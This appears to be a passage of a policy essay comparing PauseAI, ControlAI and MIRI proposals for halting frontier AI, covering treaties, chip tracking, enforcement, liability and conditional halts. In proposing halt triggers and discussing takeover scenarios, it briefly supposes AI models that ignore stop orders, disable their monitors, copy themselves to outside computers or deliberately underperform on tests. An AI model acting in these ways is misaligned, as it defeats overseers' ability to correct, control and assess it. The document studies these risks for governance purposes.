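In 2024 PauseAI suggested that governments could enforce the ban the way they ban illegal pornography. By April 2026 it was using a better comparison, biosecurity, where it says limits on dangerous research have worked quite well. Funders and journals review particular experiments, such as those that would make a virus spread more easily, and sometimes withhold the details, rather than keeping all of biology secret. A similar rule for AI would withhold a method only after someone had shown that it made a specific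 danger much worse, for example by removing the safeguards from published models. PauseAI's demand on algorithms needs to be redesigned in this way, though it would then be much less effective at keeping training expensive.

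## A treaty that binds every country

Both PauseAI and ControlAI want worldwide rules, because limits on training or on publishing algorithms would achieve little if companies could move the work abroad. They rely on different arguments, and only one is still strong if there is no sudden takeover.

### Two arguments for worldwide reach

According to the defector argument, a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so a single country that continues development can undo everyone else's restraint. The argument holds only if the superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage or something close to one, so that the countries that had stopped could not defend themselves against it.

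According to the competition argument, no country will stop for long while its rivals carry on, because it would lose exports, military strength and its best researchers. The argument depends only on ordinary rivalry. Governments make the same argument about fishing quotas and corporate taxes.

The arguments also differ about who has to take part. The defector argument requires every country to join, even a poor one with one hidden data centre. Under the competition argument, a country's closest rivals have to join, but countries too far behind to threaten its industry don't.

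The defector argument still holds for engineered viruses, since a virus made with a model from one careless country could kill people everywhere. But, as with the single-attempt argument, this doesn't justify a worldwide limit on all large training runs.

PauseAI's stated reason for a global pause is competition. It wants governments to negotiate a treaty at a summit, like the one Britain hosted in 2023, and have every member of the United Nations sign it. It also says individual countries can and should pause now, especially the United States, or even just California, because nearly all the leading companies are there.

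Besides approving training runs and deployments, PauseAI's agency would meet regularly to discuss the progress of safety research. Its inspectors would visit data centres, AI developers and chip factories. Governments would look for secret training runs by tracking chips, watching electricity use, following large payments and rewarding whistleblowers.

PauseAI compares this agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the proposed agency would be more powerful. The IAEA checks that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and a country doesn't need its permission to build a power station. An AI company would need permission from PauseAI's agency to train a model and again to release it.

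ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on digital technology and peace, gives some support to the competition argument. It points out that governments mean several things by "sovereign AI". Control over data centres and cloud services is largely compatible with international cooperation. The ambition to train the most advanced models at home is more of a problem because, even without superintelligence, it sets countries competing and can make them less willing to accept outside safety limits.

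### From a global agency to a coalition of strong countries

ControlAI's position goes back to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft treaty that limits training to 10^24 operations. Andrea Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, wrote it with Akash Wasil. In the preamble, they warn both of a catastrophe for all humankind and of races between countries and between companies that make a catastrophe more likely.

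Countries that joined would promise to:

- ban the development, possession and use of any AI system above the limit, by soldiers as well as civilians;
- ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation they take;
- report where large concentrations of advanced chips are;
- write emergency plans for stopping a training run or withdrawing a model, and test them regularly;
- report anyone they suspect of building highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council;
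- set up a hotline between national leaders.

The ban on possession and use, taken literally, would have made GPT-4 illegal, because OpenAI used far more than 10^24 operations to train it. PauseAI, by contrast, would leave existing models in use.

Miotti and Wasil left the hardest part, creating an international agency, for later. Countries would promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating one. The agency would verify compliance, adjust the limits, and research how to control powerful AI. It could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. Until the agency existed, the treaty would depend heavily on what governments chose to report about themselves.

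ControlAI proposed the inspectorate and shared laboratory in Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* to guard against both rivalry between countries and rogue development by governments or anyone else, so in 2024 it was still using both arguments.

The defector argument has dominated since then. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), its submission on American AI strategy, told the Trump administration that superintelligence would threaten the United States "no matter who creates it". It recommended an international deal in which countries such as Britain, France and China would accept American safety standards, impose equivalent rules on their own companies and governments, and pay their share of the cost. These terms suited an American audience, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to sign a treaty that it had to describe as accepting American standards.

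In September 2026 Miotti wrote that a superintelligence in any country would threaten every nation and every citizen. He wanted strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else builds it, and he no longer wanted a global regulator. These countries would start with bilateral agreements, backed by "credible deterrence" and the West's control over the chips that companies need.

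PauseAI and Miotti each propose a membership that would better suit the other's argument. PauseAI worries about competition, which comes from a handful of countries, but wants all 193 UN members to sign. Miotti worries that anyone might build a superintelligence, but only strong countries would have to agree to his rules. His coalition would use deterrence to bind every other country, including those that never consented.

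### Twenty countries, two of which refuse

Suppose that 20 countries can train the most powerful models. Eighteen sign a treaty to stop, and two carry on.

If a decisive strategic advantage is possible, suppose that each country that carries on has a 30% chance over the next decade of building an uncontrollable superintelligence that defeats everyone. If it isn't possible, suppose instead that each of them does the rest of the world the same amount of damage, for example through accidents and cyberattacks, and that all 20 together would do 100 units:

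| Countries that carry on | Chance that at least one builds a superintelligence that defeats everyone | Damage if nobody can defeat everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 100 |
| 10 | 97% | 50 |
| 2 | 51% | 10 |
| 1 | 30% | 5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and the real chances wouldn't be independent, because an easy way to build a superintelligence would be easy for everyone. But the pattern shows why people who fear a takeover care so much about holdouts. If a superintelligence can gain a decisive strategic advantage, the world still has a 51% chance of disaster when 90% of countries comply with the treaty. The first country to sign lowers the chance by about 0.03 percentage points, and the last lowers it by 30.

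If no one can gain a decisive strategic advantage, the same 18 countries prevent 90% of the damage, and each signature counts equally. The world would be a little better off if the two holdouts joined.

The holdouts would also gain at the others' expense. If more advanced AI added half a percentage point a year to their growth, they would be about 5% richer after ten years than if they had signed. Most governments would dislike giving up that growth, but many already put up with larger differences in wealth between themselves and their neighbours.

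How much this matters depends on which countries the two are. If they are small, the other 18 can probably tolerate their success. If they are the United States and China, the other 18 have given up little that they were likely to achieve, and the treaty hardly affects the companies it was mostly aimed at. So without a takeover, whether the leading countries sign matters more than how many countries do.

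### Who has to sign

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, the next closest competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

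They treat these short delays as a reason for global enforcement. Someone who cares only about competition can be more hopeful, because two countries signing would remove most of the competitive pressure for a couple of years, leaving time to bring in the next few. The estimates date from 2025, though, and the gaps may have changed.

If there is no takeover, the best reason for a wider treaty is that companies could move to countries that haven't signed, as they already move profits to tax havens. But they would still need chips, and the countries that make the chips could attach conditions to selling them. Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement along these lines in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It would limit the spread of advanced chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does for nuclear weapons, and an international agency would monitor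 each country's own AI rules. A system like this can cover a data centre in a country with no AI industry, even if that country's parliament hasn't ratified a treaty.

The demand for a universal treaty should therefore change. The countries that can train the largest models should negotiate the treaty, others should be free to join, and chip exporters should deal with countries that become havens for training the treaty forbids. PauseAI's reason for a treaty would still hold, and the agency it proposes would have far fewer governments to satisfy.

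Miotti's proposed coalition of leading states has a different justification. It would protect its members from competition with one another, even if no superintelligence could ever conquer them. To do so, it would need China as a founding member. Miotti asks the United States and its allies to act first and seek agreements with other countries, but MIRI estimates that competition would break up such a coalition within months if China stayed out. China would also need some reward for staying, because a country that learns to make its own advanced chips has much less to lose by leaving. Members could agree on a halt, or on something milder, such as the conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

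### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have written the fullest draft of a treaty against superintelligence. They acknowledge many other dangers, including war, terrorism and dictatorship, but say humanity could probably survive them. They want a halt mainly because they think misaligned AI might take over and cause human extinction, and they don't think developers are on track to prevent this. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher made the defector argument that the treaty has to cover the whole world because superintelligence developed "anywhere on Earth" would threaten people everywhere.

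The main provisions are:

- An executive council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, runs the agreement. Each can veto any decision.
- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, at the site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Governments have 120 days to move every cluster with the power of more than 16 leading chips of 2023 into declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor it.
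- Members track new chips from the factory onwards, and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement.
- Members ban research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train.
- A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours if the council demands a surprise inspection, up to 20 times a year.
- Members may use sabotage or military force, as a last resort, to stop anyone from building superintelligence, whether or not that country has joined.
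- A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. It remains subject to military force afterwards.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and strong controls on misuse were in place. They recognise that no government is ready to sign it today.

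They also argue that people who don't fear a takeover could support the halt, because it would help with unemployment, misuse and unstable relations between countries. They may be right about the halt, but the argument is much less likely to hold for the enforcement, which they designed for a world where one violation could kill everyone.

### Inspections and chip tracking

Arms-control treaties have relied on inspections for decades without anyone needing to believe that a single hidden missile would end the world. Inspections reassure each country that its rivals aren't cheating, so the competition argument supports them as well. Scher and colleagues point out that the START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to hundreds of inspection visits in its first few years, and that the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

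The difference without a takeover is that inspectors would have more time. Suppose a country secretly starts a project that doubles the efficiency of its software in the first month. If r is 1.3, the software is a thousand times as efficient after little more than five months, so an inspector who arrives after six is too late. If the first doubling takes six months and r is 0.7, the same inspector finds software that is only twice as efficient. Scher and colleagues give a member accused of cheating five days to explain itself, half the maximum under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and think even five days may be too long. Without an intelligence explosion, the convention's ten days would be enough.

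The proposed treaty may also make cheating too easy for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A surprise inspection requires the whole council to agree, so either country could veto one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues also expect American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other, which helps, but a veto would leave a suspicious country with no way to look inside the building. The veto is a flaw whether or not one fears a takeover.

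The case for tracking chips is similar, because members can't verify any limit on training without knowing where the largest clusters are. The difference is how small a cluster they have to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Their own limit is 16 chips, well below that point.

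If the training limit were about 5 × 10^26 operations, the level of the largest models people already know well, a thousand leading chips from 2023 would take about 16 years at full speed to reach it. Inspectors could ignore clusters of that size for now and concentrate on larger ones that they can find. They would have to lower the threshold as software improved, and watch for companies that split a training run between several buildings. Chip tracking would therefore still be justified, but for a different reason and with a much higher threshold.

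A ban on selling chips to any country outside the agreement is harder to justify. A country that wants chips for its hospitals and weather service threatens nobody, and a ban might push it to buy from smugglers or support a rival manufacturer. Exporters could sell to it if it let inspectors visit. Scher and colleagues would already let outsiders rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor it.

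In an appendix, they sketch a gradual route to the agreement, and the case for this route depends much less on a takeover. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and elections. Later the two countries would notify each other of large training runs and exchange confidential lists of data centres. These steps would be useful in almost any future, and the countries could stop at any step they thought sufficient.

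### Deterrence and force

Scher and colleagues would limit military action. A government would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first, publish its reasons, and stop when the danger had passed. It couldn't annex territory or use the threat as an excuse to change another government. They say nations would strike anyway if they felt threatened enough, so clear rules are better than leaving this implicit.

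But a country could become a target fairly easily under the draft. Members would assume that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The limit of 10^24 operations is less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, which people all over the world can download. A country that trained a smaller model than V3 could therefore be accused of trying to build superintelligence, and its government would have to show otherwise.

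They justify pre-emptive action by the "scale and speed" of the threat. Rejecting the advantage claim removes most of the scale, and rejecting the explosion claim removes most of the speed. Without those claims, their legal argument is also weaker. They cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which protects a country's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and a foreign company training a better chatbot is not an armed attack.

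Suppose that bombing a data centre has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war. Someone who thinks the data centre has a 30% chance of producing a superintelligence that kills everyone might accept that risk, but someone who expects it to produce more cybercrime and slightly faster growth abroad should not. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, such as the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, were against countries without nuclear weapons. Most of the dangerous work would happen in the United States or China, where nobody is likely to bomb a data centre.

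The threat could also be dangerous because a government believed in the takeover story, even if the story were false. If American leaders thought that China was months from a system that would let it rule the world, they might attack to prevent it, and Chinese leaders who expected this might attack first. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a project at the think tank RAND, proposes that the two countries rely on mutual restraint, assurances to each other, and making their own societies more resilient, instead of threatening preventive war. This approach makes most sense if neither side could suddenly gain complete dominance, because a country can then survive being somewhat behind.

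Without the takeover premises, the case for military enforcement no longer holds. Even a one-in-five chance that those premises are true is a weak reason to keep the threat as a precaution, because a mistaken air strike on a great power would do great harm. Countries would keep their ordinary right to defend themselves, for instance against a foreign data centre running a cyberattack on their power grid. Sanctions and export controls would still be justified as ordinary ways to make members keep their promises. Miotti doesn't say whether his "credible deterrence" includes force. If it means only the loss of chips and trade, the competition argument can still support it.

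### An international monopoly

Critics object that an international body controlling advanced AI would itself hold dangerous power. Under the MIRI draft, a French company would need signatures from an American and a Chinese official to train a modest model. The council could also require devices that let it switch chips off remotely. Other members could suggest amendments, but the United States and China could together change the agreement for everyone.

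GUARD, the shared laboratory in *A Narrow Path*, makes this concern more serious. One reader summarised the idea as a Manhattan Project for intelligence, with a ban on competitors and more attention to international stability. The same reader suggested that GUARD could sell shares in itself and subscriptions to its AI, as companies do now. It would then be a monopoly with a profit motive.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but they argue that the present course is much worse. They think a private company will probably build the first superintelligence with very little public oversight, and that perhaps one to ten people will control it. If it is aligned, those people might have power that nobody could challenge, and a dictatorship could become permanent. They argue that a halt would give governments time to build better institutions,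 and that narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse in the meantime.

This is a good reply if the company would gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the choice is then between two monopolies, at least one of which answers to governments. If nobody can gain such an advantage, the alternative to the treaty is several powerful companies and governments competing with one another. Some of them might still become far too powerful, as a government with good surveillance software could within its own country. But a treaty that lets two countries decide who may train AI could concentrate power more than the situation it was meant to prevent. Rejecting the takeover premises therefore strengthens this objection.

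Governments could answer much of it by giving the jobs to different bodies. The international body would inspect and publish what it found, national regulators would issue the licences, and no laboratory would have the exclusive right to do advanced research. Governments could also admit more countries to the council and remove individual vetoes. A council of fifteen would take longer to decide than a council of two, but without an intelligence explosion it would usually have enough time.

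## Measures that rest on other risks, and how the rest could be redesigned

PauseAI would give its international agency power over both training runs and releases. The case for power over releases doesn't depend on a sudden takeover, and neither do PauseAI's demands on liability and copyright. Its demand for democratic control depends on one only partly. But PauseAI lists liability and copyright under the heading "Other measures that effectively slow down", so a reader who sees no danger in fast AI development would need another reason to support them.

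### Approval before release

PauseAI would let a company release a model only after testers had found no dangerous capabilities in it. It wants common standards for the tests and independent red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its faults. PauseAI doesn't give a separate reason for this rule, but the obvious one is that criminals, like everyone else, can use a released model. This is true whether or not AI improves itself, so the demand needs no change.

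The wording is too strict, though. Finding security holes takes much the same skill as exploiting them, so nearly every good programming model has a dangerous capability. A regulator would have to ask whether the company had reduced the danger enough, for example by checking who its customers are.

In its briefing for lawmakers, ControlAI demands that a company make a safety case before it develops or deploys an AI system. A safety case is a robust argument that the system won't use the capabilities that worry the regulator. The regulator could prosecute a company that broke the prohibitions, revoke its licences and delete its AI systems. Requiring a safety case before release is reasonable, because people can test a model that already exists, but it is much harder to make one for a model that nobody has trained yet.

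Testing is also less reliable than either group would like. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that although a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions very well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests a randomised trial to see whether non-experts could make one with the model's help.

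Such a trial has to be fairly large. Suppose 5% of beginners complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task using only the internet, and 20% complete it with the model. With 100 people in each group, the organisers would expect 5 successes against 20, a difference very unlikely to be due to luck. With 10 in each group, they would expect 0 or 1 against 2, and would learn almost nothing. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe, and PauseAI agrees that tests alone are not enough.

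A rule about release also doesn't cover models that companies use only internally. According to *One Year of PauseAI UK*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament and the main architect of the EU's AI Act, told a PauseAI gathering that the Act's code of practice could be made to cover internal use. Companies should probably need approval before giving a model real work to do, whether internally or externally.

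### Liability for crimes

PauseAI wants to hold developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems, because this would give developers more reason to make the systems safe. This argument doesn't depend on an AI takeover. Progress also slows if a company delays a product to make it safer, but that is a by-product of the liability rule.

ControlAI's summary of *A Narrow Path* mentions neither liability nor copyright. The group relies on licences and criminal penalties.

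The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed almost the opposite of PauseAI's rule. *Liability for Misuse of Models* explains that he would offer developers a route to legal protection when other people misuse their models. He compares this to phone fraud, where victims can't sue the phone company even if a fraudster cheats thousands of people. But a developer would remain liable if its own model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

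The telephone comparison works for fraudulent emails, which criminals can write without help. It works less well when a model supplies the skill, such as by writing a program to break into a bank, because phone companies don't give criminals that kind of help. A sensible rule would make developers liable for misuse if they had neglected reasonable precautions. It would also cover harm that an agent does on its own, which PauseAI's wording misses if nobody has committed a crime. Keep the Future Human goes further and would treat creating highly general, capable and autonomous AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, so developers would owe compensation even if they had been careful.

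Liability works less well when the harm is greater than the company can pay for. Suppose a precaution removes a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident. A company that would have to pay for the accident has good reason to spend up to $100 million on the precaution, which is what it's worth. But if the accident is a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, and the company has $100 billion, the precaution is worth $100 billion to the world and only $1 billion to the company, which can't lose more than it has. Liability is therefore a good way to deal with fraud and ordinary accidents, but governments need to approve models that could help cause a pandemic in advance.

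### Training on copyrighted work

PauseAI gives three reasons for banning training on copyrighted material. It "helps with copyright issues, slows growing inequality and slows down progress towards superintelligence".

The first reason is enough for an illustrator, no matter how fast AI improves, though she might do even better under a law that required companies to ask permission and pay.

The inequality argument is weaker. A ban would protect some people's incomes, but it might also protect the richest companies from smaller rivals, because they could most easily afford to license books and newspapers.

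The last reason depends on why someone wants to slow AI down. An extra year could be extremely valuable if a takeover might happen within months of some breakthrough, but it matters much less if progress is gradual. The ban might gain about a year. If it made training only a third as efficient, software that improves threefold a year would make up the loss in that time. The ban would also affect the wrong models, since an AI that designs viruses learns from genetic sequences, not novels.

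The copyright ban therefore stands as a protection for artists, but its use as a brake on superintelligence mostly lapses.

### Democratic control

The main goal in PauseAI's *Theory of Change* is a global halt until we know how to develop frontier AI "safely and under democratic control". PauseAI's reason for democratic control is that a superintelligence would be too powerful for one company or country. That reason is much weaker if no one can gain a decisive strategic advantage, but there is another good reason for democratic control within each country.

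*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the legal research institute LawAI, proposes advice and consent for major government deployments of AI, the kind of approval that the US Senate gives to treaties and senior appointments. It argues that presidents are constrained partly because they need soldiers and civil servants, who have their own values and could go to prison for obeying an illegal order. An AI system could be perfectly obedient and would not fear prison. If a government replaced enough of its staff with AI, it would remove one of the main checks on its power, even if the AI were no cleverer than the people it replaced.

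In *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI wants transformative AI to stay "under human control". This differs from PauseAI's demand for democratic control, because AI controlled by a dictator would still be under human control. Someone who fears only an AI takeover might accept that, but someone who fears tyranny needs democratic control as well. PauseAI's demand is therefore justified by the risk of tyranny rather than of an AI takeover, and should apply mainly to how governments use AI.

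### Rules for the remaining risks

PauseAI's and ControlAI's other demands mostly need redesign or lapse without the takeover premises. To redesign them, we need to know which danger the new rule is for. Three dangers don't depend on a sudden takeover: misuse, gradual loss of control over agents that companies and governments have put to work, and concentration of power. Each calls for a different rule:

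| Danger | Trigger | What the rule covers | When it ends | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A trial shows that a model gives beginners real help with a weapon | Release, and protection against theft | When safeguards or public defences remove most of the added danger | Any developer, however small, in as many countries as possible |
| Gradual loss of control | Agents take over work that people couldn't quickly take back | The use of agents in essential services | When staff show that they can run the service without the agents, with regular checks afterwards | Operators of those services, in each country |
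| Concentration of power | A company's spending, or a government's use of AI, passes a set level | Mergers, secret projects, surveillance, replacement of officials | When the company or the government's programme shrinks below that level | The largest companies, and governments themselves |

Rules against misuse need the widest international reach, because a model that let many more people carry out serious cyberattacks would do harm far outside the country that made it. Bales illustrates the scale of ordinary misuse with WannaCry, a cyberattack that cost Britain's health service £92 million. The rules should apply based on what a model helps people do, whatever its size. They should also start before release, because thieves could copy a model on the day its training ends.

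Where people use the model matters more for gradual loss of control. Bales describes two ways that accidents could get worse. A company might use AI because it is cheaper than people, even though it makes more mistakes. Or the AI might make fewer mistakes but fail everywhere at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each run on different software that fails one day in 100. On a typical day one hospital is in trouble, and the others can take its patients. If all of them switch to a single model that fails one day in 1,000, each hospital is ten times as reliable, but every three years or so all 100 close on the same day.

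A limit on training would do nothing about this. A useful rule would require a hospital or power company to be able to switch its agents off and keep operating, and to practise doing so. Companies would dislike paying staff who are needed only on practice days, but without them nobody would know how to take over.

The size of a single model is a poor trigger for rules meant to prevent concentration of power. Writers for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, argue that rules for frontier AI should depend mainly on the company and less on its models. The rules might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing power, including one that never releases its best model and uses it only to strengthen itself. Governments need separate limits, which parliaments and courts would have to enforce, because ministers are unlikely to halt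 their own surveillance programmes. Bales notes that states can already use facial recognition to identify protesters.

### Where the remedies conflict

A rule that reduces one danger can increase another. If governments stop companies from publishing powerful models, criminals can't download them, but neither can small companies, universities or journalists. The models stay with the few companies that built them and perhaps with the intelligence services. If governments encourage companies to publish their models, power spreads more widely, but more people can misuse the models.

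Some of this conflict can be reduced. A company could give security engineers and public researchers access to a model well before it went on general sale, and a regulator could stop the company from using the unreleased model to drive its customers out of business. Misuse rules could also cover only a few catastrophic abilities, so that most models could still be published. But people who fear bioterrorism would still want stricter limits on release than people who fear their own government.

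Liability has a similar problem. A large company can pay for lawyers and insurance more easily than a small one, so a strict rule may leave fewer companies in the business. Hospitals that want several suppliers, in case one fails, would then have less choice.

The conflict over obedience is even sharper. *Law-Following AI* proposes that agents in high-stakes jobs, such as government, should be designed to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would refuse to help a president arrest his opponents illegally. But people who fear loss of control want agents to accept correction, and an agent that refuses some orders on principle may also refuse orders it should follow. A reasonable compromise is to let agents refuse to act but not resist being switched off. The president could still shut the agent down, but he would then need to find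 people willing to make the arrests.

### Two models for a conditional halt

A conditional pause is a surgical pause in which test results determine when developers stop and when they may resume. In the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate, one contributor argued in detail for a conditional pause over an immediate ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4.

His example of a trigger was autonomous replication, in which an AI copies itself onto other computers and keeps itself running without help. A company would stop when its model could do 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, and would go on only when it could show that the danger wouldn't arise. Stopping at that point leaves some room for error. If replication takes ten steps, a model that can do only eight of them will fail however often it tries. Once it can do all ten with 80% reliability, it will complete the whole sequence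 about 11% of the time, so if a thousand copies each tried once, about a hundred would succeed. The company therefore has to stop before the model can do the last two steps.

The contributor thought a later pause would give researchers better models to study and would probably win more support as the evidence grew. He also thought a conditional rule would be easier to pass because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. He admitted that a flat ban is simpler to explain and harder for companies to cheat on. It also carries less risk of stopping too late. None of the advantages he claimed depends on an intelligence explosion being impossible, but most are larger if progress is slow.

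The Conditional AI Safety Treaty applies the idea to countries. The non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed it in Time in November 2024, building on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended. Countries would agree now to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping control, and government safety institutes would decide when that was. Otto Barten, who had called for a pause with PauseAI's founder in 2023, worked out the details with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Their main provisions are:

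- Training compute is only a first filter, which tells officials which models to examine. The institutes set the threshold and revise it.
- Public auditors test these models at intervals during training, with access to their inner workings, and can require a safety case.
- Accredited private auditors check the company's security, its management of risk and whether its staff take safety seriously.
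- If an institute finds the risk unacceptable, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, its government must make sure that development pauses.
- Cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much computing they use.
- The treaty ideally covers military as well as civilian models, and must include the United States and China.

Their treaty exempts no international laboratory, so it is much less threatening than ControlAI's GUARD to people who fear a monopoly. They also want companies to report incidents, because they expect governments to act only after concrete harm.

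The treaty doesn't depend on a fast takeover. In a post about it, the Existential Risk Observatory treats a fast takeoff as one possibility. It thinks a world with several powerful AI systems is also realistic, and that aligned systems could then help people defend themselves against hostile ones. Nobody has worked out whether the defenders would win. The group also says that the treaty leaves out gradual disempowerment, mass unemployment and extreme inequality, so other measures would still be needed, like the rules for hospitals and governments.

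Its weakest point is the word "unacceptable". The Time article suggested letting companies develop general AI if they could show that the chance of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, which it said was the level we accept for nuclear reactors. (The later paper cites an American goal for reactors of 0.01%, but that is for damage to the core, which need not harm anyone outside the plant.) With 100 such models running for 50 years, the chance of at least one loss of control would be about 10%. That may be tolerable if people can shut the system down and repair the damage, but it would be far too high if each failure meant extinction. Nobody could establish such a low figure by testing alone, because it would take about 150,000 years of trouble-free use, spread over many copies, to be 95% confident of it.

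### The training limit, rewritten

PauseAI's original demand can be put briefly as "no training above 10^25 FLOP until proven safe". The conditional treaty supplies most of what is needed to rewrite it:

| Part | PauseAI's demand | Redesigned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned run above 10^25 FLOP | Above about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, audits start. A halt starts only if the model fails a published danger test or causes a serious incident |
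| Scope | All general AI systems above the limit | Further training, release and unsupervised use of that model, and of any other that fails the same test |
| Exit condition | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | Auditors repeat the test with the safeguards in place, and the model passes. The halt lapses after six months unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons |
| Reach | Every member of the United Nations | Public, private and military developers in the countries that can train at this scale, with conditions on chip sales to other countries |

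The threshold for audits is around the size of the largest models that people already know well, and the regulator would review it every six months. If officials adopted the licences in ControlAI's American briefing, which would require a risk plan and shutdown procedures for training above 10^25 FLOP, they would already have much of the necessary system in place. ControlAI also wants licences for data centres that can do more than 10^17 operations a second, or about a hundred leading chips of 2023. A data centre of that size would take about three years to reach even PauseAI's limit, so a regulator could raise this figure too.

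Any compute threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* discusses the general problem using the philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. If the rule is meant to protect pedestrians, "vehicle" is only a proxy for danger to them, and the two may not match. Training compute is likewise only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. The regulator should therefore be able to call in a model below the threshold if there is good reason to think it dangerous, for instance because the company trained it on data about viruses.

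There would be three tests for a halt at first:

- In a trial, beginners who use the model are at least twice as successful at the key steps of making a dangerous virus as beginners who use only the internet.
- An agent can do 80% of the steps needed to copy itself to outside computers and keep running.
- An agent ignores an order to stop, or disables the software that monitors it.

Tests will miss some dangers, so incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could also trigger a halt. European regulators should hear of such events anyway. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the official guidelines count cyberattacks and a model copying itself out of a secure environment as serious breaches.

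Suppose, under this rule, a company tells the regulator that it plans a training run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Auditors test the model when it is a quarter trained and again when it is half trained, and find nothing alarming. When it is nearly finished, they run a trial with 200 volunteers. Five of the 100 who use only the internet succeed, compared with 20 of the 100 who have the model. The halt begins that day. The company may not continue the training, sell the model or let it work unsupervised, but its engineers may study it and retrain it to remove the dangerous ability, which the American House bill would forbid during its pause. They filter the biological data and train again. Three months later, new volunteers do no better with the model than without it, and the halt ends. A rival would have to stop only if its own model failed the same trial, so every company has a reason to remove dangerous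 abilities early.

If the halt followed an incident instead, other companies would stop only if their systems had the same fault. A company shouldn't be able to stop its competitors by carelessly causing an accident.

The rule leaves out PauseAI's condition of democratic control. The parliament that passes the law sets the tests and can change them, and the regulator answers to parliament. Rules for how a government may use the finished model belong in a separate law.

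### The danger of acting too late

Advocates of a flat halt object that rules like this wait for evidence, which would come too late in a fast takeover. Software might become a thousand times as efficient in about five months, and a trial with volunteers could take most of that time. A model able to take over might also deliberately do badly on the tests. The Time article described a similar danger, that another invention like the Transformer might bring human-level AI within a few months' training, and proposed having the treaty in place before that happened.

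That is only a partial answer, because it deals with delays in parliament but not delays in testing. Da Rui and Fournes point out that a protest movement has to exist before a political opportunity appears, and the same is true of a regulator. Governments could therefore pass the rule, hire the auditors and choose the tests now, and wait for evidence only before ordering the halt. But if an intelligence explosion took weeks, even this might not be fast enough.

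Supporters of the redesigned rule can reply that a flat halt is very hard to justify if the takeover premises are false. It would then hold back medical and scientific research, perhaps permanently, to prevent a disaster that was not going to happen, while criminals and governments kept using the models they already have.

Advocates can answer that extinction is so much worse than lost research that even a small chance of it justifies a halt. This is a strong argument, but the choice also depends on whether governments would adopt the halt. Suppose the premises are true, and a flat halt would prevent a catastrophe 70% of the time and the redesigned rule 40% of the time. If governments have a 5% chance of adopting the halt and a 20% chance of adopting the rule, campaigning for the halt prevents the catastrophe 3.5% of the time and campaigning for the rule 8% of the time. The halt is the better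 choice only if its chance of adoption is above about 11%. These numbers are invented, and a campaigner might reasonably think that demanding a halt makes the milder rule more likely to pass.

People who give the takeover premises a serious chance could also add a trigger designed for that case. Officials would struggle to recognise an explosion in its first weeks, but they could measure what share of AI research runs without people approving each stage. If that share passed some level, say half, the company would have to stop unsupervised research until auditors had checked whether progress was accelerating. At the rate Anthropic's share was growing in 2026, a company might reach the trigger soon. If r were below 1, the company could resume after losing a few months of automated research. If r were above 1, the halt would have begun before the explosion had gone far, provided the auditors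 had set the level low enough.
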